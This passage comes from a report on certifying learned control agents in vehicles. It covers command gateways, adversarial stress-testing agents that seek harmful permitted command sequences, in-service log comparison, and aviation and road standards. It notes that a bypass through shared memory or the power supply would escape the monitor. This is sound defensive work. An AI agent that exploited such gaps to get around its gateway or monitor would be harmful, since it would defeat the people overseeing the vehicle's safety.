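Engineers can also use guided search to look for harmful sequences of permitted commands. They replace the vehicle's agents with ones rewarded for bringing the simulated vehicle closer to a safety limit, and let them send anything the gateway permits. On the weaving van, such an agent would probably find the four-second rhythm quickly, because each swing brings a larger reward than the last.

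Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) used a related method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Their program searched simulated encounters for the most likely sequences of events that would bring two aircraft dangerously close despite the avoidance system. Engineers can then study each sequence and fix the cause.

One such sequence disproves premise 4. A search that finds none is evidence for the premise but not proof, and the evidence is stronger if the searching agents have more freedom than the real ones, such as full knowledge of the monitor's rules and control over when gusts arrive. Engineers should also replay the worst sequences on the real vehicle, because simulation results may not carry over, as with the PASTA filter.

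#### In-service monitoring

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each operate for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure supports a claim that the dangerous failure rate is at most about 3 in a million per hour. That is far from 1 in a billion, but monitoring can reveal problems long before an accident. If the backup controller normally takes over once every 100 hours and the rate doubles after an update, data from a fleet of this size will show the change within a day or so.

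Monitoring can also test premise 1 directly. The gateway and the flight controller each keep a record of messages, and a program compares the records after every flight. A command that the flight controller received but the gateway never sent must have come by another route. The comparison can't detect a bypass through shared memory or the power supply, because neither produces a message.

### What the certification rules allow

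Aircraft developers assign each function a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence. A gateway could lower the level required for the agents behind it, but existing guidance limits the reduction. Under SAE's ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophic outcome requires errors in two independent parts, one part can be at level A and the other no lower than C. The gateway and the control-side checks would then be at A and the agents at C.

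For conventional software, the standard DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Moving from A to C therefore removes only 9 objectives, and most of the reduction comes between C and D.

#### SAE and EUROCAE

Level C is also the highest level that the first aviation standard for machine learning will cover. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the August 2025 draft, which covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Developers may not use the standard if the hazard assessment puts the learned part above level C, so separation could decide whether they can use it.

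The standard's first issue would still not cover many of the agents described so far, because they learned by reinforcement. A second issue is meant to cover them. The two bodies had hoped to publish the first issue in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

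#### The FAA

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes "learned AI", which is fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance. The FAA gives learning systems a lower priority, expects them to remain a research topic for more than three years, and says they may need new regulations.

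This conflicts with one of the main claims made for isolation, that the proof still holds when someone retrains the agents. The roadmap does allow for the possibility that the assurance for a learning system could be built into its operating environment, and a gateway with control-side checks is one way to do that. But the FAA also has open questions about runtime assurance, including how confident anyone can be in the backup and why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safety. On the multicopter, the backup isn't the primary system because it can retrace a path and land but can't inspect a power line. Establishing confidence in the backup requires the kinds of evidence described above.

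The roadmap recommends gaining experience where less is at stake. It suggests that level D may be enough for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems that could cause a loss of control. A vehicle like the multicopter is therefore a more realistic first case than an airliner.

Research for the FAA has moved on to the highest design assurance level, DAL A. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) construct a safety argument for a hypothetical aircraft that uses neural networks and three cameras to find the runway's centre line after touchdown. A conventional flight management system and autopilot steer the aircraft. The argument has to show that the system does what its users need, meets its requirements, and has no unacceptable side effects. Much of the isolation argument concerns only the last of these.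 The report covers networks trained on labelled examples and states that it isn't FAA policy.

#### EASA

European rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) did not yet list this second proposal when it summarized its work for a conference in September.

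EASA's March 2024 guidance covers models that are fixed at approval. A new draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation that may run with no person present. EASA (2026) opened the draft for comment until 12 August, and it was still a proposal in September.

The conference paper says that the effort should match both the risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". It also says that an AI tool an organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies the tool's output. The same reasoning would favour agents behind a gateway, but EASA applies it to tools, not to software that flies an aircraft. A gateway also falls well short of full verification, because it checks only whether a command is permitted and not whether it is right.

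#### Road vehicles

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is more permissive. It rates safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and uses "QM" for parts that need only ordinary quality management. Engineers may split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, one rated D and the other QM. If the gateway and the control-side checks fully meet the requirement, the learned agents could in principle be rated QM. The engineers would have to show that no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply or an error in the map, can make both sides fail.

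ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on learned components, including their data and how to monitor them after release. Neither it nor ISO 26262 makes it easy to approve agents that learn on the road. ISO 26262 requires engineers to analyse the impact of every change to safety-related software, and agents that adapt as they drive would change continually. A manufacturer could argue that agents classified as QM are outside this requirement, but only if the separation is convincing.

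### Plug and Fly Avionics

Systems that reorganise themselves pose a further difficulty for certification, even if they don't learn. On current aircraft, configuration tables determine which computer runs which program and when. These tables don't change while the aircraft operates, and certification covers that fixed arrangement. Annighoefer and colleagues want to replace this arrangement with Plug and Fly Avionics, a platform that detects its own hardware, assigns functions to computers and reassigns them after a failure.

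By one estimate, a current aircraft has about 4,000 functions and connected devices on 50 computers. If each could go on any computer, there would be 50⁴⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, a number with almost 6,800 digits. Most would be useless, but nobody could approve the rest one by one.

Their solution resembles a gateway. A planner works out a new arrangement, probably with complex optimisation methods that nobody could certify to a high level. It therefore gets a low assurance level and its own partition. A "virtual qualification authority" at level A examines each plan before it takes effect:

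1. It confirms the identity of the connected hardware, and the copies of the authority on different computers agree that they have the same plan.
2. It calculates the probability of each dangerous failure under the new arrangement and compares it with the permitted limit. A similar assessment covers security.
3. A second execution unit runs the plan with its outputs switched off, using live or recorded signals.
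4. If the plan passes, the two execution units swap roles in a single step.

When a plan is rejected, the aircraft continues with its existing arrangement and ordinary backups, so safety doesn't depend on getting a new plan quickly. Premise 4 treats silence the same way.

This design moves the burden of proof from the planner to the checker, and its weakness is the checker's size. The multicopter's gateway only compares a few numbers with fixed limits, but the qualification authority needs a model of the whole aircraft's hardware, functions and failure rates. The prototype model has about 190 classes of object. Annighoefer and colleagues call certifying the authority to level A "a huge challenge", and suggest a core of fewer than 10 classes that would interpret the rest. They also say that automatic security assessment is immature, and that regulators might require two differently built authorities.

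The 2021 paper is a proposal and reports no tests of the complete system. Its authors acknowledge that a virtual authority is incompatible with current certification procedures, but they believe it could be equally safe.

A more modest design would let the agents choose only among arrangements that engineers had approved in advance. With 12 arrangements, the gateway would check that the request is a number from 1 to 12 and that the vehicle's current mode permits that arrangement. Engineers would have to test 132 possible switches between arrangements, which is practical. Restricting the choices keeps the gateway small enough to prove correct, but Annighoefer and colleagues reject this approach for their own platform because it limits what the system can do.
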